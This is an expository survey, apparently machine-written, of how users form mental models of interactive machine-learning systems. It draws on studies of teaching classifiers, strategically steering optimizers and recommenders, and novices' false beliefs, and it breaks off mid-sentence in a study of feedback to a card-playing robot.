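# Users' mental models of interactive machine-learning systems, and what happens to them when the algorithm changes

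## Interactive machine learning and the user's mental model

In interactive machine learning, a person helps build a system by giving it examples or corrections, seeing the updated result at once and responding to it. People do this when they drag misfiled mail into the right folder, provided the mail program learns from the move, or when they rate songs to redirect an online radio station. After enough of this, a person may start to know roughly what a correction will change before making it. Researchers in human-computer interaction call the knowledge behind such anticipation a mental model. "Understanding how the AI works" can mean several quite different things, so researchers must settle what the knowledge is about before they can measure whether people acquire it, how accurate it is and how well it survives a change in the system.

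### Training, inspecting, correcting

*Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) brought the term into research on human-computer interaction. It proposed that users should train a classifier (a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes), view its classifications and correct them. Fails and Olsen's tool, Crayons, classifies the pixels of camera images. Their paper *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* gives the example of a designer who wants a camera to follow a hand. The designer creates two "crayons", Skin and Background, and paints a few strokes of each on a photograph. Crayons trains a classifier on those strokes and overlays its guess for every pixel on the picture. The designer paints where the guesses are wrong, then checks the new result. In the paper's illustration, the first classifier labels too much of the picture as background. More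 Skin strokes correct most of the hand but cause some of the background to be labelled as skin, which another round of painting corrects.

The cycle has to be quick. Fails and Olsen put the limit for training at one to three seconds, beyond which painting and viewing stop being interactive. They used decision trees, which classify by a series of simple tests, because neural networks took far too long to train. They also wanted designers to need no knowledge of machine learning. Crayons computes about 175 properties of each pixel, and the designer never has to think about any of them. The cycle was originally meant to let people ignore algorithms, and whatever they learn about the system is a by-product.

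*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) contrasts interactive machine learning with the traditional process, using a project on proteins as an example. Machine-learning practitioners grouped protein structures into clusters and met with biochemists, who objected that two proteins did not belong together or that some cluster was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the parameters and computed new clusters for the next meeting. After such a long cycle, a model has changed in several ways and can differ drastically from the previous one. In interactive machine learning, updates are rapid (the model changes immediately after the user's input), focused (one particular aspect changes) and incremental (the change is small).

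These properties let users learn by trial and error. When a change appears immediately, the user can trace it to the correction they just made. When it affects only one aspect of the model, there are few other changes to confuse it with. And when it is small, most of what the user had already noticed about the model still holds. The biochemists had none of these advantages, because a good deal changed between meetings and someone else made the changes.

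Amershi and colleagues discuss only people who knowingly teach a system, and leave out websites that adapt to visitors' clicks without their knowing. This limit also makes sense for mental models, since people who do not know they are teaching a system have no reason to experiment.

Interacting with a model gives users an opportunity to learn how it behaves, but does not guarantee that they will. Wu, Weld and Heer, in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, agree that updates are rapid, focused and incremental, but add that they are also local. A user corrects what is on the screen and may not see how the correction affects everything else. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, argue that users can reconstruct a model's logic only approximately from changes in its behaviour alone, which makes it hard to anticipate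 what input would push the model in the desired direction.

### The learner and the trained model

Both difficulties arise even in sorting email. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her mail program to file messages for her. Mail from her colleague Bob should go to a sports folder if it mentions hockey, to a project folder if it concerns their joint work, and otherwise to a folder for Bob. If she moves one of Bob's hockey messages into the sports folder, she can only hope that the program will learn from the topic and not the sender.

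This is supervised learning, in which an algorithm infers a rule for new inputs from past inputs paired with the correct outputs. Each pair is a training example, which here is a message and its correct folder. Features are the properties of an input that the algorithm uses, such as how often each word occurs in a message.

Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, distinguish the learning algorithm from the trained model, which the word "system" tends to merge. The learning algorithm, or learner, is the procedure that turns training examples into a model. The trained model is a function that computes an output for any input, including inputs that were not in the training examples. Musicians who use their software, the Wekinator, to turn gestures into sound can see this distinction because they can choose among several learning algorithms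 as well as supply the examples.

For Alice the learner might be naive Bayes, which Kulesza and colleagues used in their prototype mail program and which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It gives every folder a score: the folder's share of all filed messages, multiplied by a probability for each word in the new message. The highest score wins. The probability of a word in a folder is

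(occurrences of the word in the folder + 1) ÷ (total words in the folder + number of different words across all folders)

where the added 1 prevents a word that has never appeared in a folder from reducing that folder's score to zero.

Suppose two of the folders, Sports and Project, each hold ten messages and eighty words, with twenty different words between them. The sender's name counts as a word. "Bob" occurs nine times in Project and never in Sports, so its probability is 10/100 in Project and 1/100 in Sports. "Hockey" occurs four times in Sports and never in Project, so its probability is 5/100 in Sports and 1/100 in Project. A message consisting of these two words scores twice as high for Project as for Sports, so the program wrongly files it in Project.

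Alice moves the message to Sports. The learner adds it to its counts, and an identical message would now go to Sports, by odds of about 5:4. Alice may think the program has learned that hockey is a sport, but her correction also raised the count for "Bob" in Sports. For a message containing only Bob's name, the odds in favour of Project have fallen from 10:1 to less than 5:1. Once she has filed seven of these hockey messages in Sports, a message containing only Bob's name goes there too.

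The table of probabilities changed every time, while the counting rule stayed the same. Alice was dealing with one learner and a succession of trained models, each replacing the last. Any such replacement is an update, whether it comes from new feedback, new data or a new algorithm.

### Three things to know about one mail program

A user of the mail program can know how the learning algorithm responds to input, what the current trained model will output, or where that model makes mistakes. Users may well know one of these without knowing the other two.

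The developer who wrote the filter knows how the learner responds to a new example. One more hockey message from Bob in Sports will make "hockey" and "Bob" more probable in that folder, raise the folder's share of the mail, and make every other word slightly less probable there, because the folder now holds more words in total. This kind of knowledge also includes timing. Sokol and Flach (2020) note in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* that users of a film recommender need to know whether their ratings take effect immediately or after a delay. But the developer has never seen Alice's mail, so he cannot say where the next message from Bob will go, let alone whether Alice would want it there.

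Suppose an assistant has watched Alice's inbox for a month during which nobody corrected anything. Having noticed that mail from Bob nearly always goes to Project, the assistant can predict the folder for almost any message. The assistant knows the trained model's answers but not what would happen if someone moved a message, and can't identify mistakes without knowing what Alice means her folders to contain.

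Alice may have noticed only that Bob's hockey mail gets misfiled, and she searches for it by hand before every match. She doesn't know whether a given message is in Project or in Bob's own folder, and she has never wondered what moving it would do. But she knows part of the program's error boundary, the division between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong.

People can sometimes get from one kind of knowledge to another. Someone who can predict the program's answer and also knows the right answer can work out the mistakes. Someone with the counting rule, all the filed messages and enough patience could calculate every answer. If Alice had only two folders, knowing that a message was in the wrong one would tell her which one it was in. But each step requires something beyond the initial knowledge, and people often lack it. An experiment in which users learn to predict a model's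 answers is therefore not yet evidence that they could teach it, and people who teach it well may still be poor judges of when to trust it. The proposal that people need a theory of mind for AI systems mostly concerns the systems' answers and failures, and less their response to teaching.

### What makes a mental model usable

This research draws on the psychologist Donald Norman's account of mental models, published as a chapter of *Mental Models* (Norman 1983). Norman calls the thing that a person is learning or using the target system. Designers and teachers devise a conceptual model of it, which is meant to be accurate, consistent and complete. The mental model is what the user actually has in mind, and it develops through using the system. Its purpose is to help the user understand and predict what the system does, so people must be able to "run" it in their heads. In Norman's view,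 mental models have to work, but they need not be technically accurate and usually are not. Norman adds that a researcher's description of somebody's mental model is itself a model, which takes observation and experiment to establish.

Norman thought that most people's mental models are incomplete and contain superstitions, and that people forget parts of their models and confuse similar devices. He watched experienced users of pocket calculators press the CLEAR button several times before starting a problem. The simplest type of calculator needed two presses, but users of the other types, which needed no clearing, pressed the button anyway. The belief that those calculators needed clearing was mistaken, but the habit was safe on every type and saved people from remembering which types needed it.

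A calculator, however, stays the same while its user gets to know it. Alice has a harder task, because she has two of what Norman calls target systems. Her corrections change the trained model but not the learner, so what she knows about the learner can stay true through hundreds of corrections, while what she knows about the model may go slightly out of date with each one.

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) sorts mental models by depth. A functional model covers how to use a system but not how it works in detail, while a structural model gives a detailed understanding of how and why it works. Norman uses "functional" more broadly, to mean only that the model does its job. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of a simple but useful model. A novice who believes that a computer remembers what they typed once they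 press "save" knows next to nothing about computers, but can correctly predict that switching it off without saving will lose the work.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how deep a user's mental model needs to be. Sokol and Flach hold that a structural model would be ideal but that a functional one is often enough, and Teso and colleagues say much the same. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza and colleagues put more weight on structure, arguing that a purely functional model may lack the concepts a person needs when something goes wrong. Alice's mail suggests that both views can be right at different times. "Move a hockey message or two and the rest will follow" is a functional rule, and it works well for her for weeks. Then Bob's project mail starts to arrive in Sports. Her rule doesn't explain why, and all she can do with it is move more messages. If she knew that the program counts senders'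 names along with other words, she would immediately suspect that Bob's name was the cause.

A mental model can be deep without being accurate. Its soundness is the extent to which it agrees with how the system works. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza and colleagues distinguish soundness from completeness in the explanations a system gives. A sound explanation contains nothing but the truth about the system, and a complete one contains the whole truth. The same distinction can be applied to mental models. If Alice believes that the program uses the words in a message, her model is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the size of the folders. If she believes that the program recognises topics, her model is unsound, but she will still make the right prediction for most of her mail, because messages on the same topic tend to share words.

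An unsound model can therefore be worth having, so soundness cannot be the only test. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) describe "useful mental models" as representations that let people predict how a system will behave. This is a little too narrow, because people also teach these systems and act on their answers. A mental model is usable if the user predicts, teaches or decides better with it than without it, whether or not it describes the mechanism correctly. A sound model can fail this test. Alice could learn the naive Bayes formula by heart and be no better at guessing where a message will go, since she cannot multiply the probabilities of two hundred words in her head. A model can also pass for one purpose and fail for another. The knowledge behind Alice's habit of searching for Bob's mail before a match improves her decisions but not her teaching.

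## Learning how an algorithm responds by teaching it

A person who trains a machine learner by giving it examples can watch how each example changes the model. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl et al., 2020) uses the term active teaching for choosing training examples while finding out from the learner's responses which examples help. Its example is a person teaching a household robot which part of the home is which. The owner knows the layout perfectly but knows nothing about the robot's algorithm. The robot's map changes whenever the owner names a spot, and the owner can use that change to choose which spot to name next.

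In active teaching, a person who does not yet know how the algorithm behaves chooses the examples. This differs from active learning, in which the algorithm selects the inputs for a person to label, often those for which its predictions are least certain. It also differs from machine teaching, in which the teacher already knows the algorithm and works out the smallest set of examples that will produce the right model.

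Choosing examples well can save a teacher a lot of work. Göpfert and colleagues cite mathematical results in which a teacher with complete knowledge of the learner does exponentially better than one who picks examples at random. *The Machine Learning Algorithm as Creative Musical Tool* (2016) describes how, in practice, people can build accurate models from very few examples if they keep adding them where they would help the model most, for instance near the boundary between two classes. Nobody tells the robot's owner this, so the owner would have to discover it.

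Göpfert and colleagues treat the ease of that discovery as a property of the algorithm, which they call intuitiveness. An algorithm is intuitive if people who work with it towards a shared goal quickly get better at doing so, without training or explanation before or during the work. The improvement has to show on new problems, because on a single problem the model will usually improve as examples accumulate, even if the user has learned nothing. If the algorithm and the right answers stay fixed, the model's accuracy depends only on the examples the user chose, so it can serve as a measure of the user's skill. The definition doesn't require users to hold correct beliefs about the algorithm, in keeping with Norman's view of mental models.

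### Eight hundred people and thirteen maps

To find out whether any algorithm meets this definition, Göpfert and colleagues recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw a square map divided into areas of three colours and could click eight times to teach the map to a computer. Each click gave the computer the colour of one point. The computer immediately retrained, drew its predicted boundaries as black lines over the map, and showed a score out of 100 for the share of the map it now coloured correctly. Everyone began with the same warm-up map, then taught twelve others in random order. The whole task took about ten minutes, and participants earned a bonus for high scores. The instructions explained the goal and the black lines but gave no hint of how the computer learned.

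Half of the participants taught a nearest-neighbour learner, which gives every point the colour of the closest click. The other half taught a decision tree, which divides up the map with a series of tests. Within each half, 200 people saw their earlier clicks marked on the map and 200 did not. For comparison, the researchers simulated 200 participants per group who clicked at random.

With the nearest-neighbour learner and visible clicks, people did no better than random clicking on the first map but beat it on every later map. An analysis of variance confirmed that human and random scores changed differently across the maps (p < 0.0001), though the effect was small, accounting for about 1.4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. With the decision tree, people clearly beat random clicking from the start, but their lead did not grow over the twelve maps. Göpfert and colleagues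 conclude that the nearest-neighbour algorithm is intuitive, but that the data do not show this for the decision tree.

Their definition requires people to improve at teaching an algorithm, so, oddly, one that everybody taught perfectly at the first attempt would not count as intuitive. The people who taught decision trees evidently started with some useful understanding, which one might well call intuition in the everyday sense.

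Comparing the two learners directly takes care, because one learner may get more out of careless examples than another. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of research on correcting image classifiers, describes a comparison in which ten people used Crayons, a tool for classifying pixels, to separate skin from background. They took three to four minutes to reach the target accuracy with one training algorithm and more than ten with another. They finished sooner with the algorithm that generalised better, even though each of its updates took longer. These times don't show that people understood that algorithm better.

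Göpfert and colleagues dealt with this problem by subtracting the average score that random clicking earned with each learner. On the adjusted scores, people did better with the nearest-neighbour learner from the third map onwards, and their scores rose more steeply (p = 0.026). They report that the decision-tree group's adjusted scores rose too, which is somewhat at odds with the earlier finding of no improvement. It seems safest to conclude that practice helped more with the nearest-neighbour learner and may not have helped with the decision tree at all.

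People who could see marks where they had already clicked scored higher with both learners. With the nearest-neighbour learner they also improved faster, outperforming random clicking from the second map, while people without the marks did so only from the seventh. Göpfert and colleagues suggest that the marks help more with this learner because the clicks are, in effect, its model. It stores only a set of coloured points, so displaying those points shows its whole state. The tests in a decision tree follow less directly from the points.

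People may have improved because they learned about the algorithm, or only because they got used to the task. After a few maps, anyone might notice that it is wasteful to click three times in one large area. The decision-tree group provides a partial check, since it had the same interface, instructions and amount of practice. If familiarity explained all of the improvement, this group should have improved as much as the nearest-neighbour group. But the two groups taught different maps. The researchers generated each map by training a learner on eight random points, and used nearest-neighbour maps for one group and decision-tree maps for the other. The shapes of the areas therefore differed along with the learner, and either difference could have affected how quickly people improved.

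Göpfert and colleagues also didn't ask participants to predict where the black lines would go after a click. The scores show that participants came to choose better examples, which is the purpose of knowing how the algorithm responds, but they don't show what participants believed about it. The researchers recorded no personal information about participants, so we can't tell from the results whether some kinds of people improve more than others.

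### Answering untruthfully, to good effect

In that experiment, participants controlled only where to click, and the computer took the colour from the map, so the clicks were always true. When the algorithm picks the inputs and the user supplies the answers, a user who understands the algorithm can steer it by giving a false answer that will have a good effect. *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee et al., 2020) gives the example of a film viewer who did not enjoy a particular Hobbit film but clicks "like" anyway, hoping to get more fantasy films of that kind.

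Colella and colleagues studied steering with Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the highest point of an unknown curve when each measurement is expensive. It goes through the following cycle:

1. Measure the height of the curve at one position.
2. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all measurements so far. For every position, the model gives a best guess of the height and an uncertainty, which is small near past measurements and large far away from them.
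3. Add the uncertainty to the best guess at every position, and measure next wherever the sum is greatest.
4. Refit the model and repeat until the measurements run out.

The sum in the third step, known as the upper confidence bound, can be high at a position either because the curve is probably high there or because little is known about that position.

Suppose that the optimizer has found a small peak at position 8, where its best guess is 65 and its uncertainty is 5. At position 3, its best guess is 35 and its uncertainty is 30. The sums are 70 and 65, so it will measure near position 8 again. A person who can see the whole curve knows that the true peak is at position 3. If the person had exaggerated the previous measurement, taken at position 5, the best guesses nearby would have gone up too. A rise of 10 at position 3 would have brought its sum to 75 and sent the optimizer there next.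 The exaggeration changes only the best guesses, because the uncertainty in a Gaussian process with fixed settings depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their results.

Twenty-one participants did this task. Each saw the true curve, the optimizer's best guess, a band showing its uncertainty and all previous answers. The optimizer chose a position, and the participant entered a height by moving a cursor up or down. The on-screen instruction was to enter the curve's height at that position, but the participants' goal was to help find the maximum, and they could enter any height. After practice, everyone worked through ten curves with ten answers each, then twenty with five answers each. The score was the greatest true height found so far, so a false answer could not raise it directly.

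The baseline was the same optimizer working alone with the true heights, on the same curves and from the same starting positions. People scored higher than the baseline overall (p < 0.001), and their scores rose faster from one answer to the next (p = 0.031). Only two of the 21 did worse. One reported not understanding the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see what the system would do.

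The baseline is equivalent to a participant who always tells the truth, so the gain must have come from untrue answers. Colella and colleagues measured the distance between each answer and the true height on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 was the most that the screen allowed. The average was 19.7, with a standard deviation of 26.1 and a long tail of large values, which suggests many small departures from the truth and a few very large ones. Moderate steering appeared to go with the best scores.

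### Whether understanding caused the gain

In their abstract, Colella and colleagues attribute the faster results to "users who understand how the optimization works". Their experiment supports this explanation less firmly than it supports the gain itself. They compared the nine participants who reported good knowledge of the method with the twelve who reported poor knowledge, and the two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. The only significant result was an interaction with the number of answers given (p = 0.042), which could mean that the knowledgeable participants reached similar scores in fewer steps. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and participants rated their own knowledge after seeing how they had done.

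The twelve participants without prior knowledge may have worked out during practice how the optimizer responded, which would explain why they did almost as well as the others. But the study didn't test what participants believed about the optimizer, and a crude rule such as "answer high near the peak and low elsewhere" might account for much of their performance. Someone who follows that rule has, at best, a functional mental model of the optimizer.

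The sample makes it even harder to tell what an ordinary user would learn. Of the 21 participants, 18 had a background in computer science, technology or engineering, and 16 had at least a master's degree. Even participants new to this method were probably used to reading graphs with uncertainty bands.

In a small pilot without the display of past answers, best guesses and uncertainty, people were much less able to steer the optimizer, which suggests that the gain depended on understanding what it was doing. The paper gives no figures for the pilot, but the result agrees with Göpfert and colleagues' finding that visible clicks speed up learning. In both cases, people did better when they could see more of the information the learner was acting on.

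*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's beliefs about an algorithm change their behaviour, in an experiment with 750 participants and a music player that the researchers had built. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the player learned people's tastes. Those told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. Participants also behaved differently if they expected to receive personal recommendations at the end, which suggests that they were trying to influence those recommendations and not simply obeying the description.

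Pressing "like" more often isn't strictly steering, because the likes may all be sincere. The survey that followed found examples closer to steering. Nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour in daily life to influence recommendations, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. Others kept separate accounts for different moods.

So beliefs about a learner change the input people give it. But the participants got their beliefs from a written description, and the player did not respond to their behaviour during the experiment, so they had no chance to correct false beliefs. Cen and colleagues leave the question of how users form such beliefs to future work. Colella and colleagues let people see the effects of their answers but did not measure their beliefs. Neither study tests whether practice leads people to beliefs that make them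 better teachers.

### Learners that allow for steering

If users choose their answers to steer the algorithm, a learner that takes every answer at face value is built on a false assumption. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2019) presents a learner that models its teacher as planning ahead. The learner is a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options to find the rewarding ones. In the paper's task, the options are words. The program asks whether a word is relevant to a target that only the user knows, and uses the answer to choose the next word.

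Unlike a truthful teacher, who answers each question on its merits, a planning teacher also considers how the answer will affect which question comes next. Peltola and colleagues give an example with ten options in a row, where the chance of reward forms two peaks, one higher than the other. The program begins with option 6, which has only a 6% chance of being rewarding, so a truthful teacher would almost certainly answer "no". The planning teacher answers "yes" because that makes the program more likely to try an option near the higher peak next.

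To learn from such a teacher, the program has to treat an answer as a choice made for a purpose. It assumes that

probability of an answer = exp(β × value of that answer) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over both answers

where the value is how much good the answer would do the teacher by influencing the next question, and β is how consistently the teacher picks the better answer. If β is 0, the teacher answers at random. Suppose that "yes" has a value of 0.6 and "no" a value of 0.4. With β at 20, the figure that Peltola and colleagues used, the teacher says "yes" about 98% of the time. The program does not know these values, since they depend on the hidden target. It works backwards, and looks for the target that would have made the answers it received the most sensible ones to give.

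This can speed up learning considerably. If there are only two options, an ordinary learner has to try both several times to find out which is better. A perfect planning teacher always says "yes" to the better option and "no" to the worse one, so a program that can rely on this needs only one answer, about either option, to identify the better one.

In simulations with 100 words, teachers that planned their answers improved the results of even an ordinary learner, and improved them further when the learner allowed for planning. But when the teacher was simply truthful, the learner built for planners did much worse than an ordinary one, because it treated truthful answers as planned. To guard against this, Peltola and colleagues built a third learner that mixes the two assumptions and estimates from the answers how much weight to give each. It did about as well with each kind of teacher as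 the learner built for that kind.

They then tried this with ten students and researchers, who helped the program find twenty target words by answering fifteen yes-or-no questions about each. Every participant worked with both the ordinary learner and the mixed one, in random order and without knowing which was which. The mixed learner gave better results, and the difference was statistically significant after twelve questions. In the simulations, it had no such advantage when teachers answered truthfully, which suggests that participants' answers were partly strategic. But the paper compares scores, not individual answers, so it doesn't show how often participants said "yes" to an irrelevant word.

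People also change what they provide when they teach by demonstration rather than by giving answers. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments that people perform a task differently when they mean to teach it than when they are just doing it. Algorithms that infer a person's goal from their behaviour learned more from the deliberate demonstrations, even standard algorithms that did not account for teaching. As in the simulations with planning teachers, a learner can benefit from a teacher's effort without modelling it.

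A learner that does model its teacher may model the teacher wrongly. Sporring notes that in related methods, a mismatch between the teaching an algorithm assumes and the teaching it gets can wipe out the benefit. The user can also be wrong about the learner. Peltola and colleagues' program assumes that the user plans answers for an ordinary learner, one that takes them at face value. A user who knew that the program was more sophisticated and tried to exploit this would no longer match its assumptions.

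In a short paper for the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Sammie Katt and Samuel Kaski examine what happens when a user's mental model of an AI system is wrong. They describe a user by what the user wants the system to find out, what the user thinks the system currently believes, and what the user is trying to achieve by answering. Simulated users then steer a Bayesian optimizer through their answers. The optimizer gets much closer to the best result than it does with truthful answers when the user is right about its starting assumptions, but steering can lead to poor performance if the user is wrong about them.

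In a second simulation, Katt and Kaski had simulated users choose which items to label for a recommender. Some strategies worked about as well as labelling at random. One that they consider quite reasonable, labelling one's favourites along with items that only just miss being liked, did significantly worse. The advice to place examples near the boundary evidently does not work for every learner and every way of following it. Neither simulation had human participants, so they show how much a mistaken mental model would harm the results, but not how often people have one.

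### What practised trainers report

The experiments so far lasted between ten minutes and a little over an hour. People who train models as part of their job have far longer to learn. In *Dancing with the AI Devil*, Mikhail, Roegiest and colleagues (2020) interviewed nine such people, all clients who used Kira, a program that finds particular kinds of clause in legal documents. They had an average of two years' experience with it. To teach Kira a new kind of clause, a user highlights examples in a set of documents and starts the training. The program then lists the passages where its results match the user's highlights and those where they differ.

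Participants said their highlighting changed over time. At first they often marked more text than they would have for a human colleague, to supply context. With experience they learned when the extra text helped and when it made the model pick up too much. They compared clauses the model had missed with similar ones it had found, to find the differences. One participant, whose scanned documents contained text errors, kept a written list of which documents worked and which did not, and used it to decide which to add to the training set. The most committed users adjusted a setting that makes the model more or less permissive, to inspect cases close to its threshold.

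Mikhail and colleagues compare the resulting skill to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are without looking. They also stress that only the trained model changes, not the mathematics behind it, so what a user learns about good highlighting can carry over from one model to the next.

However, participants had trouble explaining what the program's accuracy scores meant, though all of them found the scores reassuring. Some likened a score to "a student with that grade taking a test today". Participants learned more from reading individual mistakes than from the scores.

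These are people's own accounts of how they improved, and nobody measured whether their later models were better or took fewer examples. Most of the interviewers worked for the company that makes Kira. The nine participants were clients who had kept using the feature, so the sample excluded anyone who had tried to train a model and given up.

More is known about the musicians whom Fiebrink and colleagues observed using the Wekinator. Seven composers met weekly for ten weeks, 21 students completed an assignment, and a professional cellist built eight classifiers for the movements of a bow fitted with sensors. The software gave no hints about machine learning, so users could learn how their actions affected a model only by retraining it and trying the result. The students retrained about four times per task on average.

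Ten of the 21 students indicated that they had learned to supply data that expressed their intentions more clearly. One found it crucial to exaggerate, tilting the motion sensor all the way rather than halfway. The students were not complete beginners, since they had seen a demonstration of the software and were taking a course that covered the subject. But some realised that each class should have roughly the same number of examples, which they seem to have learned from practice, since nobody had taught them this in the course.

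The cellist learned to choose her training examples according to how difficult each distinction was to learn. When she knew the software could learn a distinction easily, she varied everything else as much as possible, including the string and the bow's speed and position, so that the classifier would work across all those variations. For difficult distinctions, she held speed and string constant so that only the relevant difference remained. She had learned a conditional rule about how the algorithm responds to data, more refined than anything the ten-minute experiment could have detected. By the end, she rated six of her classifiers 10 out of 10 and the other two 9.

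Like the lawyers, she learned more from trying a model out than from its accuracy figures. The software could estimate accuracy by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the training data and testing the model on it. In four of the six tasks where Fiebrink and colleagues could make the comparison, these estimates tended to be higher for the versions she rated lower. One early set of examples had the wrong label on every instance of one class. The model reproduced the wrong labels and so scored well, but when she played, she found that it was useless.

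Trying out a model sometimes reveals a problem in the user's performance rather than something about the learning algorithm. When one classifier kept confusing two bowing techniques, ricochet and spiccato, the cellist examined her playing and found that her spiccato was too much like her ricochet. She corrected the stroke, and both the classifier and the sound of the cello improved.

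## What novices get wrong, and whether explanations help

The cellist could hear at once whether a classifier had confused two bow strokes, and she always knew the right answer. Most people who use or train a machine-learning system get less informative feedback, and they can hold false beliefs about it for weeks. Researchers have tried to correct these beliefs by explaining how the system works. The explanations usually teach people something, but it is much less clear whether they help people control the system better.

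### False beliefs that survive use

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) followed staff in a university's human resources department for six weeks. A screen outside each of four managers' offices showed how open the manager was to interruption, on a scale from red to green. A statistical model estimated this from keyboard and mouse activity, the windows in use on the manager's computer, nearby wireless access points and sound. The managers had trained it over three months by reporting hourly how interruptible they were. The researchers interviewed eight of the managers' staff about what the system sensed and how it turned that into a colour, once before the screens went up and four times afterwards.

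The eight people gave four different accounts of how the system worked. Three thought it compared current activity with average levels from the past, which was closest to the truth. Two thought it ran through a list of simple rules, such as turning red if the manager was on the phone. Another two thought it recognised what the manager was doing and looked up how important that activity was. The last thought the manager set the colour by hand from inside the office. Their accounts changed little between interviews.

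The participant who believed that managers set the colour by hand doubted that a computer could judge whether someone was free. When the screen was red although the manager was free, this participant supposed that the manager had finished some task and "hadn't hit the key". Half of the participants, including this one, had screens that also listed up to three sensor readings behind the current estimate. Tullio and colleagues had hoped that the list would improve people's understanding, but this participant took it for the manager's own justification of the colour and so made it part of the false belief.

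Beliefs about the sensors changed more. People named fewer sensors as the weeks went by but still got about two right, so a larger share of those they named was correct. Their reasons for ruling sensors out were not always good. One participant correctly ruled out cameras because they would be "too Big Brother", and another wrongly ruled out sound because the screen had not changed after she held a conversation in her manager's office. The on-screen list made no significant difference either. People who learned of a new sensor from it had nearly always forgotten it by the following week, unless it was the sound sensor.

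The study was small, and it gave people little chance to experiment. The researchers had stopped the model from learning before the screens went up, and the people they interviewed had never trained it. Users who can adjust a system might find out more about it.

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza and colleagues gave 62 people an online radio station called AuPair for five days. Listeners could rate songs, say what was wrong with them (for example, "too mellow") and specify which kinds of music to prefer or avoid. The researchers explained the program to one group, while the other, about half of the listeners, received only a tutorial on the controls. After five days, the tutorial-only group understood how the program chose songs no better than at the start, but their confidence in their understanding had risen from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, practically the same as the other group's.

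Kulesza and colleagues point out that the Wekinator's users, by contrast, learned a good deal from repeated use. The kind of feedback may explain the difference. A musician can repeat a gesture and compare the results, but a listener who hears a disappointing song cannot easily tell whether the cause was a badly chosen instruction, the program's interpretation of it, or the music library, which had songs by about 5,300 artists but lacked some that participants wanted.

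### Beliefs that affect the training data

False beliefs do more harm when a person supplies the examples. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train an object recognizer with their phones. Each person chose three similar objects at home, such as three spice jars, and took 30 photographs of each. The instructions were to make the recognizer work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone". Participants then tested it with 15 new photographs, said what they would do differently, and trained it again from scratch. They could earn a bonus for doing better the second time.

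A recognizer that has to work anywhere needs photographs taken from different angles and distances, in different places and light. Most participants had some idea of this, and 77 varied their photographs in at least one of these ways, though only 11 varied all four. The other 23 took 30 photographs of each object with no variation that the researchers could detect. Five of them explained that the photographs ought to be consistent, with one saying, "I figured I needed to be consistent when I took the picture".

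Many participants also assumed that the recognizer would read the writing on the packaging. The researchers had built it on a Google neural network already trained on a large collection of images, and only the last layer learned from the new photographs. It could use the look of a label, but it did not read the words. Four people photographed the contents as well as the container, including loose cinnamon powder, which makes sense when teaching a person who already knows that the powder comes from the jar.

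The second round of training hardly differed from the first. Hong and colleagues compared the two sets of photographs on many features and found only one significant change, which was for the worse: fewer people varied the background (p = 0.037). Of the 23 people whose first photographs were uniform, they mention only three who added some variety the second time. The average F-score barely changed, from 0.746 after the first round to 0.749 after the second. The F-score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the fraction of inputs assigned to a class that belong there with the fraction of inputs belonging to the class that the classifier finds.

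The participants' own tests help to explain why so little changed. Thirty people did not vary their test photographs at all. If every training and test photograph shows the front of a cereal box on the kitchen table, the recognizer will probably pass, and the person will learn nothing about how it would do in another room. The 22 people who said they would change nothing had an average F-score of 0.98 on their own tests, so they had no reason to doubt their method. Of another 22 who said they would add more variety, 13 introduced a new kind of variation, five may have increased a kind they had already used, and four did not add variety.

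Two attempts in about 35 minutes are a weak test of whether a belief can change. The participants also had no personal use for the result, since recognizers of this kind are mainly meant for blind people. More frequent feedback might have helped. In *How do People Train a Machine?* (Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2021), 12 novices taught a neural network to recognize sketches while thinking aloud. The network learned incrementally, so people could follow its progress during the session. Simple operations on the drawings helped them understand it, but some inherent properties of deep neural networks still confused them. Their strategies varied widely, which affected how well the network performed.

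The order of the sketches also mattered, especially early on. A novice would have trouble guessing this, because order makes no difference to many simpler learning algorithms. Alice's mail program, for example, ends up with the same word counts whichever message she files first.

### Reasonable feedback with very different results

Teachers can also go wrong without believing anything false about the task. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot's attempts at the card game Set. The cards differ in number, shape, colour and shading, and a player has to find three that are either all the same or all different in each respect. Every board had 12 cards and exactly one solution. The robot picked three cards at a time until it found the solution, and the participant scored each pick from 1 to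 10.

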